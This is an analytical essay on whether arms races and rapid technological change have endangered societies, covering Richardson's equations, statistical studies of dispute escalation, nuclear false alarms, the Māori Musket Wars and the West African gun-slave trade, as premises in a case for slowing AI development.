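# Technological acceleration, arms races and the moral case for slowing technology

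## The argument and its premises

The moral case for slowing technology starts from the premise that a society's technical power, above all its power to destroy, can grow very quickly, while its capacity to restrain the use of that power grows slowly or perhaps not at all. A society whose power outgrows its restraint becomes a danger to itself, so on this view it ought to slow the growth of its power until its restraint catches up.

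In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2020) gives a modern version of the comparison between humanity's power and its wisdom. He writes that humanity acquired the means to destroy itself in the last century, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". By wisdom he means maturity, coordination and foresight, and he thinks the risk rises as the gap widens. His remedy is for humanity to protect itself and grow wiser, so a reader could accept his diagnosis without wanting to slow technology. The mathematician John von Neumann held roughly that position in 1955. In "Can We Survive Technology?", which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses, he argued that new technologies affected ever larger areas and so left every country more exposed to their misuse in any other. He also doubted that anyone could hold technology back.

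The danger and the remedy are therefore separate claims, and the full argument needs more than a comparison of rates. It has five premises:

1. Arms races and rapid technical change have endangered societies.
2. They did so because restraint lagged behind power.
3. More time would let restraint catch up.
4. Slowing is achievable and costs less than it saves.
5. Artificial intelligence is a case of the same kind.

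The conclusion is that people should deliberately slow the development of AI. In 2026, heads of AI laboratories and more than a thousand AI employees urged some form of this.

### The terms

Technological acceleration is a rise in the rate at which new technical capabilities appear and spread. This is different from a high level of technology, since a very advanced society may hardly be changing while a poor one changes fast. One of Ord's examples is the Agricultural Revolution, which began about 10,000 years ago. Farming cut the land each person needed by a factor of a hundred. The largest foraging communities had perhaps hundreds of people, while some of the first cities had tens of thousands.

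In an arms race, rivals build up military capability unusually fast, each in response to the other. By the late 1850s, journalists were using the term for the British and French navies' competition to build stronger warships, just as ironclads appeared. That race involved new technology, but rivals can also race by building more of a weapon they already have. Technology can also accelerate without a rivalry. Premise 1 therefore covers two kinds of event, and evidence about arms races is not enough to establish what rapid change does in peacetime.

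"Restraint" in premise 2 is also ambiguous, so the premise has two readings. Moral lag is the claim that people's moral or spiritual capacities grow more slowly than their technical power. Institutional lag is the weaker claim that laws, norms and oversight adapt more slowly than technology changes.

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn measured an institutional case of what he called "cultural lag". He reckoned that by 1870 at the latest, machines were injuring enough American workers to justify a compensation system. Yet an injured worker still had to sue under a common law of negligence that had suited farms and handicraft. General state compensation laws came into force only after 1910, and Ogburn put the lag at about half a century. Germany and Austria had passed such laws in the 1880s, which suggests that American courts and legislatures caused the delay, not human nature. According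 to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept of cultural lag as subjective. The charge has some force, because calling a law late requires deciding when it was due, and Ogburn could place that date only between 1850 and 1870.

Moral lag is even harder to identify. Ord opens his book with a possible example. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its captain wanted to fire, partly so as not to disgrace the navy, and the political officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and refused. The episode can be read as moral lag, because two men applied an old code of naval honour to a weapon that might have started a nuclear war, though Arkhipov's restraint showed no such lag.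 It can equally be read as institutional lag, because on any of the other three submarines the consent of two officers would have been enough to launch.

Slowing means deliberately lowering the rate at which people develop or adopt a technology, so a technology that stalls because the engineering is hard does not count. A pause stops development or adoption for a time, and a ban stops it without a set end. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists direct-to-consumer genetic testing in the United States between 2013 and 2017 as an example of restraint. That restraint took the form of a pause.

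### If a premise fails

The conclusion needs all five premises. Without the historical claim, there is no pattern for AI to fit, although a case for caution could still rest on the properties of AI itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes such a case, which doesn't depend on the history of battleships or steam engines. It argues that because extinction is permanent and its probability is too high, developers should go slowly until the risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century.

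Arms races and rapid change may have done harm for some reason other than lagging restraint. Two governments can each be decent and cautious and still arm against each other because neither can check what the other is doing. Inspectors might address that cause, but decades of moral growth would not. Only the argument's advice to find the real cause and treat it still holds. Slowing technology might help a little by giving negotiators time, but that is a different argument.

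Premise 3, on more time, depends on whether people can learn to restrain a technology before they live with it. Suppose a technology arrives in year *T* and the laws and habits to contain it are ready in year *A*, so that society is exposed for *A* − *T* years. If the technology is delayed by *D* years and restraint develops independently, the exposure shrinks to *A* − *T* − *D* years. But if people learn to restrain a technology only by living with it, *A* also comes *D* years later and the exposure is as long as before. Ogburn thought that in his day adaptation very often followed the material change, and that adapting in advance called for unusual foresight and control. If he was right, and still is, the premise supports a narrower recommendation, which is to put money and people into laws, inspection and safety research whatever the pace, and to slow down only where the extra time has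 a definite use.

Premise 4 combines two claims, that slowing technology is possible and that it is worth doing, and either can be false on its own. If nobody can slow technology, the danger remains and the only option left is to defend against the harm. If slowing is possible but its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, people should accept the danger and look for protection with fewer drawbacks.

Finally, AI may not resemble the earlier cases. The argument could then still hold for new weapons or engineered pathogens, but AI would need a separate argument. AI might be easier to contain than its precedents, or it might allow no recovery from a first serious mistake, in which case anyone reasoning from the precedents would underestimate the danger.

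Modest doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats a multi-step argument the same way. Its caveat that the probabilities are subjective and the claims imprecise also applies here. This figure is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, since AI might deserve slowing for other reasons.

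### Three grades of endangerment

"Endangered" can mean at least three things: at risk of a destructive war, of the breakdown of a society, or of the end of humanity. A destructive war kills many people but may leave the societies that fought it standing. The breakdown of a society destroys its institutions, but other societies carry on and the survivors' descendants may rebuild, whereas the end of humanity would leave nobody to do so.

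Philosophers call the risk of the gravest outcomes existential risk, which Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines as risk to the entire future of humanity. This covers more than extinction. Ord includes a permanent dystopia and a worldwide collapse with no possible recovery, but excludes "new dark ages", terrible though they would be. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the concept not completely clear and asks, for instance, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. It is still useful to distinguish collapse from extinction. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, list worldwide societal collapse and eventual human extinction as distinct possible results of climate change, and think researchers have dangerously neglected the topic.

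The grades matter because evidence for one is not always evidence for another. If an arms race led to a war that killed millions, that is good evidence that arms races can lead to destructive wars, but not, on its own, that they can end humanity. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill people in neutral countries, on remote islands and in hiding, and most of what ends wars (exhaustion, surrender, a victor who wants living subjects) takes effect long before that point. Anyone who argues from war to extinction therefore has to supply a mechanism, and the argument then depends on whether that mechanism is plausible. The B-59 episode, for example, is evidence about extinction only when combined with a further claim about what a full-scale nuclear war would do to people everywhere.

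Humanity's long record of survival is not very reassuring either. If humanity gained the power to destroy itself in the last century, as Ord holds, then the thousands of years of war before that did not test whether it could survive having that power. Extinction would also leave no one to look back, so anyone who studies the past will find that it has not happened yet. Ord therefore calls for foresight instead of trial and error, which works only when there are second chances.

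Some critics object to the grading itself. As *Endgame Philosophy* describes Bostrom's scheme, genocide is by definition not an existential risk because it strikes one people and not the whole species, and mass suffering that humanity survives is classed as "endurable". The objection is fair against anyone who uses the grades to rank what deserves concern, but using them to sort evidence doesn't imply such a ranking. The prospect of a terrible war can justify slowing a weapon's development without any appeal to extinction.

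### Kinds of slowing

Someone persuaded by the argument might ask for any of three policies. The first is to slow all science and invention, which would delay medicines as well as weapons. The second is to slow one technology and leave the rest alone. The third, differential technological development, is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that, for example, fast vaccine production exists before cheap tools for designing pathogens.

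Which policy fits depends largely on the diagnosis in premise 2. Slowing a single technology may be enough if particular laws lag behind it, but it leaves the gap almost as wide as before if human character in general lags behind power in general.

Von Neumann doubted the selective policies as much as the general one. In the passage that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reproduces, he said the parts of technology were so intertwined that only ending all technical progress would hold back the harmful part. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within a decade. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* lists delayed technologies that seem to count against him: biological weapons since about the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and human germline editing since about 2017. Most of these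 delays have lasted well beyond a decade. But the dates don't show how much of each delay was deliberate or what was lost because of it.

Changing the order raises the question of how long to wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers delaying advanced AI, advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety. The necessary coordination may be impossible, but delaying AI alone by an extra year might still lower the total risk, assuming AI is the most dangerous of the three. A delay of centuries probably would not. Each further year of safety research is likely to achieve less than the last, and eventually the yearly gain falls below the yearly chance that another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, arrives in the meantime.

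### Moral and prudent grounds

The people who decide how fast to develop a technology have a prudent reason to slow down if they stand to lose more than they gain by continuing. They have a moral reason if they owe it to others to slow down. A firm or government that would collect the benefits while other people bore the risk may have no prudent reason to slow down, but may still wrong those people if it doesn't.

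*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes a prudential case that even enthusiasts for speed could accept if they cared only about how much humanity stands to gain. Even if each year of delay puts another galaxy out of humanity's reach, extinction could put the whole cosmos out of reach. Ord adds an appeal to duty, observing that future people may be even less able than the dispossessed of today to protect themselves from the risks imposed on them. Pope Leo XIV also appeals to duty in his 2026 encyclical, where he describes a slower adoption of AI as "responsible care for the human family" (quoted in OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'*). Moral reasons can also favour speed, because a patient who dies while a cure is delayed has a claim on the people who chose to delay it.

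A moral ground for slowing technology is independent of a belief in moral lag. Someone who thinks that only the laws are behind can still hold that officials owe it to others to slow down, while someone who thinks humanity is morally immature can want a slower pace only to stay alive.

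## Whether arms races lead to war

The historical case for premise 1 usually begins with arms races, and people have long drawn opposite lessons from them. According to a Latin maxim, anyone who wants peace should prepare for war. Lord Grey, Britain's Foreign Secretary when it entered the First World War, wrote afterwards that great armaments "lead inevitably to war" (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). The two views rest on different ideas of how a rival responds to weapons.

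### Spiral and deterrence

In Grey's view, arming starts a spiral. A country may build warships only to protect its ports, but its neighbour cannot see that intention, and ships that protect one coast can blockade another. So the neighbour builds ships too, the first country takes these as a sign of hostility, and both end up with more weapons and less trust. The spiral grows out of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, explains why the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. A state that does not want its neighbour's land then has more reason to fear the neighbour's army, and may attack out of fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis worked out this argument in 1978, and *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*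 (2013) credits him with a more thorough theory than anyone had offered before.

The Latin maxim relies on deterrence. Suppose the neighbour does want the port. It has to weigh the port's value against the chance of failure and the lives it would lose, and every warship the first country builds makes an attack less attractive. A commentary in War on the Rocks even claims that every war after an arms build-up happened because the side attacked was weak.

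Which mechanism applies depends largely on what the rival wants. Weapons make a rival more dangerous if it is frightened and less dangerous if it is greedy, and a government often can't tell which kind it is facing. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) uses a game of successive decisions to show that two rivals who both want to avoid violence can still end up fighting, but only when information is incomplete. In the same model, an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and sometimes the absence of one leads to violence.

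Rivals in an arms race seldom build at the same speed, so one may pull ahead for a while and then expect to lose its lead. Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, argues that this gives the leader a motive to go to war while the advantage lasts. Two countries could therefore deter each other at the start and end of a race but still fight in the middle.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write down the causes of war as equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of the spiral has two of them:

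dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The fatigue coefficients a and b measure how much the cost of a country's own arms slows further arming. The grievance terms g and h stand for whatever would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms, and they can be negative if the two are on good terms.

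Suppose that a = b = 1, g = h = 1, and both countries start with no arms. If the reaction coefficients k and l are equal, the two countries arm at the same pace, so x = y. When both coefficients are 0.5, the first equation becomes dx/dt = 1 − 0.5x, and growth stops when x reaches 2. When they are 0.9, the equation is dx/dt = 1 − 0.1x, and growth stops at 10. When they are 1.1, it is dx/dt = 1 + 0.1x, which is positive at every level of arms, so growth never stops.

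| Reaction coefficients (k = l) | Arms after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 17.2 | 190.9 | none |

In general, a race settles if ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. Near that threshold, a modest change in how strongly the two countries react to each other has a huge effect in the long run but little at first. After a year, the race that will level off at 10 has reached 0.95, and the one that will never level off has reached 1.05. Someone looking at military budgets early in a real race could hardly tell which course it was on.

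If the reaction coefficients stay at 1.1 but goodwill replaces grievance, so that g = h = −1, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x − 1. Two countries with exactly 10 units of arms each would stay there, but from 9 they would disarm and from 11 they would race. Richardson thought the European powers had been in balance in 1907 and 1908, and that slightly less arming might have averted the First World War. If he was right, slowing the buildup slightly at the right moment would have saved millions of lives. But this conclusion depends on taking the equations literally, and few historians are likely to accept it.

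One reason for doubt is that the model does not include war. Richardson interpreted runaway arming as war, but one of his critics thought bankruptcy was a more natural interpretation. The equations also leave out budgets, strategy and changes in what the weapons can do. Richardson knew the equations were crude and said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

They also assume that each country reacts at once. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay, so that each side responds to both sides' arms as they stood some time earlier. This delay alone can destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. With reaction coefficients of 0.5 in the example above, any delay longer than about 1.05 years makes the gap between two slightly unequal rivals oscillate more and more widely, producing the swings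 in superiority that worry Morrow.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, and took the exponential growth he found as support. But Smith points out that spending could also grow exponentially because each country's arms industry pushes for more, or because both countries are responding to a third. Surveys of later work have found only limited evidence of stable reactions of the type Richardson described. India and Pakistan appeared to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear. Richardson himself noted that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. His equations show clearly how a spiral could work, but they provide little evidence that spirals cause wars.

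### Counting disputes that became wars

The statistical argument became prominent in 1979, when the political scientist Michael Wallace counted how many of 99 serious disputes between major powers had escalated to war. To decide whether an arms race had preceded a dispute, he fitted a curve to each side's military spending and multiplied the two smoothed growth rates. This was meant to give a high score only when spending grew rapidly on both sides. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

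Critics found two problems with Wallace's stark result. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates, which can make a surge by one country look like a race, since 20% times 5% gives the same score as 10% times 10%. He also split the large wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so the two world wars provided most of the evidence for his result.

Paul Diehl tried to fix both problems in 1983. He counted an arms race only when average spending on both sides grew faster than a set threshold, and he counted each dispute once, however many countries took part. Among major powers between 1816 and 1970, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (23%), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12%). A gap that size could easily be chance, but with only 13 such disputes, Diehl would probably have missed any effect that wasn't very strong. His recoding undermined Wallace's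 figures but didn't show that arms races are harmless.

Mike Horn reanalysed Wallace's data with another measure and got a result between Wallace's and Diehl's. Morrow, quoted in *Literature Review* (2011), reports that Horn found at most 9 of 15 six-year arms races ended in war, and 6 of 13 twelve-year ones. He gives Diehl's count as 3 of 12. Morrow's own reading was that disputes after an arms race escalate more often than others, but not overwhelmingly.

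The disagreement was now about whose measure and whose list of disputes to use, so Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried the alternatives. Whichever she used, the link between arming and escalation was positive and statistically significant, and it remained when she removed the controversial pairs from the world wars. In one test, she applied Diehl's measure to disputes between major states and found that 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the 204 others (8%). She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had coded as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

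Sample's figures are more credible than Wallace's, and they suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came first. But arms races do not inevitably lead to war, since about three quarters of the disputes that followed one stopped short of it. In addition, 17 of the 31 wars had no arms race before them.

The pattern may also be limited to a particular era. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample extended her work to smaller states. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of escalation in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not between a major state and a minor one. After the Second World War, the pattern among major states disappeared. Nuclear deterrence may be the reason, although wars between major states have been so rare since 1945 that any pattern would be hard to find. Disputes over territory were much more likely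 to escalate than others in nearly all circumstances, so the issue in dispute may matter more than the build-up.

### Races without disputes, and races as symptoms

Wallace, Diehl and Sample all started from disputes. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that comes from observing only some cases. If an arms race deters a rival from making a threat, there is no dispute and the race never enters the data.

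Studying only disputes can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race and another 100 do not. Among the racing pairs, deterrence prevents most quarrels, so only 20 have a dispute, and 10 of these go to war. Among the other pairs, 60 have a dispute and 12 go to war. A researcher who looks only at disputes will find that half become wars after a race and a fifth do otherwise, and will conclude that racing makes war more likely. But the racing pairs had 10 wars and the others had 12. The same method can also understate the danger of racing, because it misses any tendency of arms races to cause disputes.

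In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) looked for arms races between 1816 and 1993 among strategic rivals, meaning states that see each other as threatening enemies, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than rivals that did not. If deterrence had been the main effect, they should have had fewer disputes. This is better evidence for the spiral model than any count of disputes alone.

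Even if arms races are often followed by war, the weapons may not be to blame. Houses with sandbags at the door flood more often than houses without them, but the sandbags don't cause the floods. Governments that expect to fight each other will likewise arm in advance. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) found that arms races are most likely where the stakes and the uncertainty are high, as in territorial rivalries or soon after a new leader takes office. Territorial disputes are also the most likely to escalate, so a quarrel over territory could produce both the race and the war.

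*Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests to distinguish a direct effect of arms races on war from an indirect or spurious one. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued for studying arms races within rivalries, since both arms races and wars tend to occur there. Gibler and colleagues had tried to account for hostility by modelling the outbreak of disputes and the outbreak of war separately, and arms races remained associated with both. But hostility is hard to measure, so a statistical model can't fully control for it. Nioutsikos, drawing on research about Greece and Turkey, proposes a stricter definition, which counts a mutual build-up as an arms race only when both countries' arming grows faster than its average for that rivalry. This at least separates arms races from the routine yearly military spending of hostile countries.

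The case for slowing an arms race depends heavily on whether the race helps cause war or is only a symptom of hostility. If the weapons add to the danger, building fewer will reduce it. If hostility produces both the weapons and the war, limiting weapons would not remove the hostility, although it might make the war less destructive.

### Military spending since the Second World War

Newer evidence is more favorable to deterrence. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studied 161 countries over 75 years. It compared each country with itself at other times and adjusted for worldwide trends. It found no significant link between a rise in military spending and conflict in the same year, or two to three years later. But a 12% rise in spending, an average year's change, was associated with a likelihood of conflict about 2%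 lower ten years later. That is about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied.

Governments tend to arm when they expect trouble, which should make military spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore think spending could reduce conflict more than they estimate. That is reasonable, but most of the decline they found was in civil conflict. A better-armed government seems to deter rebels. In the country-level data, spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states.

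They also looked at pairs of countries and again found no significant effect on direct conflict within a pair. The risk fell only when they included indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that test covered just 61 conflicts. The results also differed by type of government. A 12% rise in spending went with 3.6% less conflict in the long run for democracies and 0.84% more for autocracies, which fits the idea that the effect of weapons depends on what their owner wants.

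These findings don't overturn Sample's. A country can raise its military spending without being in an arms race, and the data start in the late 1940s, after the period in which she found escalation among major states. When Benmelech and Monteiro cut their data off at earlier dates, the link between spending and conflict in the same year was positive until 1997. A 12% rise in the combined spending of the countries in a conflict was also associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year.

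### The naval race before 1914

The naval competition between Britain and Germany is probably the best-known arms race before the nuclear age. Germany passed the first of its navy laws in 1898. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain already had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two combined, which Smith gives as a real example of the reactions in Richardson's model.

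This race is famous, but it is unclear whether it led to war. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, dates it from 1898 to 1912, and the editors who reprinted his essay in 1987 classed it as a race that petered out. By 1912 Germany was turning its attention back to its army, and Britain still had the larger fleet. A crisis in the Balkans led to war two years later. The editors matched that war to a different race, the competition between France and Germany in land forces from 1911 to 1914. Under a five-year window like Sample's, however, the naval race would count as one that ended in war.

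The naval race probably did its harm indirectly. It helped turn Germany into Britain's main enemy and pushed Britain closer to France, which made Britain more likely to join a war that began on the continent. The competition on land fits Morrow's argument more directly, because German generals feared that Russia's army would be too strong for them within a few years, and some preferred to fight before that happened.

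Huntington thought that races in the number of weapons were more dangerous than races in their quality. If so, this weakens the case against technological acceleration, because new technology mostly contributes to races in quality. The editors' list of races seems to support him. Of the six races they class as purely quantitative, four ended in war, compared with one of the six completed races in which quality mattered. But four of those five races ended in the same war, the Second World War. The list is too short, and its cases too closely connected, to support a general rule.

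He also expected the danger of war to fall as a race went on. The races that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, and those that ended without war lasted about 20. This comparison is partly circular, since war cuts a race short.

### The 1930s

The usual reply to Grey is that Hitler attacked even though Britain and France were slow to rearm in the 1930s, so they should have armed sooner and faster. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* finds this lesson as crude as Grey's. Hitler had hoped that Britain and France would not respond as Germany built up its forces. They began to respond in 1935 and 1936, and by 1939 he had accepted that his rivals had more resources and that time was against him. Unable to win the arms race, he chose to risk a general war by attacking Poland.

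If this account is right, British and French rearmament was too slow to deter Hitler but still led him to attack sooner. The account also counts against the claim in War on the Rocks that weakness explains every such war. Poland was weak, but its allies' growing strength helps explain why Hitler attacked when he did.

None of this vindicates slowing down. If Britain and France had not rearmed at all, Hitler would have come closer to the military supremacy he wanted for conquest. If they had rearmed earlier, they might have deterred him or provoked him into an earlier war against better-prepared opponents, and nobody can now say which. The case does show how dangerous it can be for one side to slow down alone when its rival intends to expand. The naval limitation treaties that several powers had signed in the previous decade were at least meant to slow the rivals down together.

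### The nuclear race

The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union was the longest on Huntington's list, and it ended without a war between them. Supporters of deterrence regard it as their best case. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model in which a race could make war less likely once both sides had enough weapons to retaliate. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a reply to them, argued that their results depended on questionable assumptions about how a nuclear war might start and what it would be like. Under most of the alternative assumptions it considered, arms races were unlikely to bring a stable peace. Mutual reductions to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war and might lower it, but near-complete disarmament could be hazardous if each side relied on its ability to retaliate for its security.

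Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack, but it is much less help against mistakes, and both superpowers came close to making serious mistakes. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers had confirmed from satellites and radars that no missiles were coming.

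On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported the launch of five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the report. He decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

Either false alarm could have started a war that nobody wanted. Both were dangerous because the arms race had given each side missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour, so each had a reason to consider launching its own before they were destroyed. It is harder to say how close the two countries came to war. In 1979 cross-checks showed that the alarm was false, and in 1983 Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do if he had passed the warning on as genuine. The two alarms show that there were opportunities for an accidental war,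 but not how often such an opportunity would have led to one.

The Cold War's peaceful end is only weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, 42 years after its first nuclear test. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for all 42 years would have been about 96% (0.999⁴² ≈ 0.96). If the annual risk had been twenty times as high, at 2%, the chance of avoiding one would still have been about 43% (0.98⁴² ≈ 0.43).

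The outcome is some evidence of how high the risk was. Someone who in 1949 thought those two levels of risk equally likely should by 1991 have put about 69% on the lower one. That would have left a 31% chance that the risk had been at the higher level, which made disaster more likely than not over those four decades.

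## Societies harmed by rapid technical change

Premise 1 also claims that rapid technical change has endangered societies, whether or not great powers were racing each other. Several well-documented cases support this claim, but whether they also support slowing technology depends on what caused the harm. If one group had a technology before its neighbours, spreading it faster might have helped more than delaying it. If the technology came from abroad, the society it hurt could not have slowed its development. And if the harm ended because people acquired more of the technology, delay might have prolonged the harm.

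### The Musket Wars

In the early 19th century, Māori tribes across New Zealand fought a series of wars with muskets from European traders. Their earlier wars, fought hand to hand with clubs and staffs, were often ritualised and caused relatively few deaths, according to NZHistory, a government history site. At first the guns made little difference. Around 1807 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took muskets into battle against Ngāti Whātua, whose men had only traditional weapons, and lost to an ambush. The early muskets were often old and of poor quality, and their owners had too little powder to practise, according to Keane's *Musket wars*.

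The Ngāpuhi tribe kept buying guns, and had a near monopoly on the trade because European ships favoured the Bay of Islands, in its territory (Hepburn-Roper, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, 2022). In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes, and visitors estimated that the tribe had only 500 muskets (Bentley, *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, 1997). The next year the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika brought hundreds more from Sydney, and his armies went on to defeat tribes from Auckland to Rotorua. Ngāpuhi put captives to work producing goods to trade for more guns. Tribes that feared attack bought guns too, and some of them then attacked others.

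Nobody knows how many people died. Keane and Bentley both estimate about 20,000 deaths, and Keane's figure includes indirect ones. That is a fifth of the usual estimate of the Māori population, about 100,000. But *Ongoing endeavour to establish NZ's 1769 population* (Chapple, 2019) traces the 100,000 figure to a guess a naturalist published in 1778, and suggests the population may have been 200,000 or more, which would make the share a tenth or less. It also reports estimates of war deaths ranging from 300 to 2,000 a year. Te Ara's *Early population estimates* attributes perhaps 700 of the 4,000 deaths a year between 1810 and 1840 to warfare, and introduced diseases killed more.

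The uneven spread of muskets among tribes explains the killing better than the speed at which tribes armed. The spiral of war and trade peaked in the early 1820s, when Ngāpuhi had many guns and most of their victims had few or none. Te Papa's *War, migration, and change* dates a set of uneasy truces to around 1830, by which time almost every tribe had muskets. Hepburn-Roper found that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s, so that decade should have been among the worst if rapid arming had been the main danger. The comparison isn't decisive, because a missionary reckoned there were already many thousands of guns in the north by 1826, so tribes were arming quickly in the 1820s too. But some of the worst later violence also fell on people without guns. In 1835 two tribes invaded the Chatham Islands, home of the pacifist Moriori, and within three decades killing,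 enslavement and disease had reduced the Moriori to about a hundred people.

A slower trade in muskets might even have made things worse. Suppose a tribe needs 1,000 muskets to be secure, and one tribe can buy 200 a year while its neighbour can buy 100. The richer tribe reaches 1,000 after five years and the poorer one after ten, so the poorer tribe faces a fully armed enemy for five years before it is fully armed itself. If both buy at half the rate, they take ten and twenty years, and the dangerous period lasts ten years. The extra time would have helped only if people had used it, for example to rebuild their forts.

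Some historians doubt that muskets caused the wars. Angela Ballara argues that the tribes fought over custom and old scores and would have done so without muskets, which only made the fighting more destructive. She and James Belich also attribute much of the warfare to the potato, another recent import, because surplus potatoes fed war parties on long campaigns. They argue persuasively about why the tribes fought, but the number of deaths matters too, and Ballara accepts that muskets raised it. Ngāpuhi seem to have understood that muskets made fighting deadlier. When two branches of the tribe fought in 1819, they used traditional weapons because they were close kin and wanted to avoid many deaths.

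The wars died down partly because tribes that had been easy targets acquired muskets and rebuilt their forts with trenches and firing positions. The campaigns had also come to take more warriors away from farming and fishing than Māori society could sustain. Hongi led 3,000 men to Rotorua in 1823 but only 350 on his next expedition, in 1825. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* describes the result as a stalemate, with large battles rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828. The muskets came from outside Māori society, and no Māori authority could have stopped every tribe from buying them.

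### Guns and slaves in West Africa

In New Zealand, captives grew the food that was traded for guns, while in West Africa the captives themselves were traded for guns. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, reports that more than 13 million Africans were shipped across the Atlantic. Nobody has a reliable count of how many others died in the raids and wars in which these people were captured. In the early 1680s the Royal African Company, an English trading company, shipped about 2,600 guns a year to Africa. By the end of the 18th century, one historian estimates, the British were shipping between 150,000 and 200,000 a year.

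The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described the slave trade as an arms race in which the choice was to "raid or be raided". European traders sold muskets and most wanted slaves in return, so a state that took no part in the slave trade got few muskets and could not easily defend itself. The result was a security dilemma, in which even a ruler who disliked the trade had a reason to join it, and each ruler who joined made the neighbours less safe.

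Many historians find this account too simple. Philip Curtin thought African rulers often fought for political reasons and sold their prisoners as a by-product. John Thornton pointed out that gun imports and slave exports could rise together without either causing the other. He thought Africans wanted more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. People also used guns to hunt and to defend themselves from behind walls.

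Whatley tested the competing accounts with annual figures for British trade from 1699 to 1807. He used gunpowder instead of guns because the records are better and guns are useless without it. Gunpowder exports and slave purchases rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.80, but that correlation alone does not answer Thornton's argument. Whatley therefore estimated the long-run relationship between gunpowder, other trade goods and slaves, and found that slave exports rose in the years after unusually large amounts of gunpowder arrived. He repeated the test with 17 harmless goods in place of gunpowder, and none produced the same result.

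Whatley also looked at times when British powder mills had spare capacity, so more gunpowder went to Africa for reasons unrelated to African wars. Slave exports still increased, which in turn attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years. This is good evidence that the cycle existed, although the figures cover only British ships and combine the whole coast, so they can't show which regions it affected. His estimate of the cycle's size is much harder to believe, because it implies that 1% more gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over five years.

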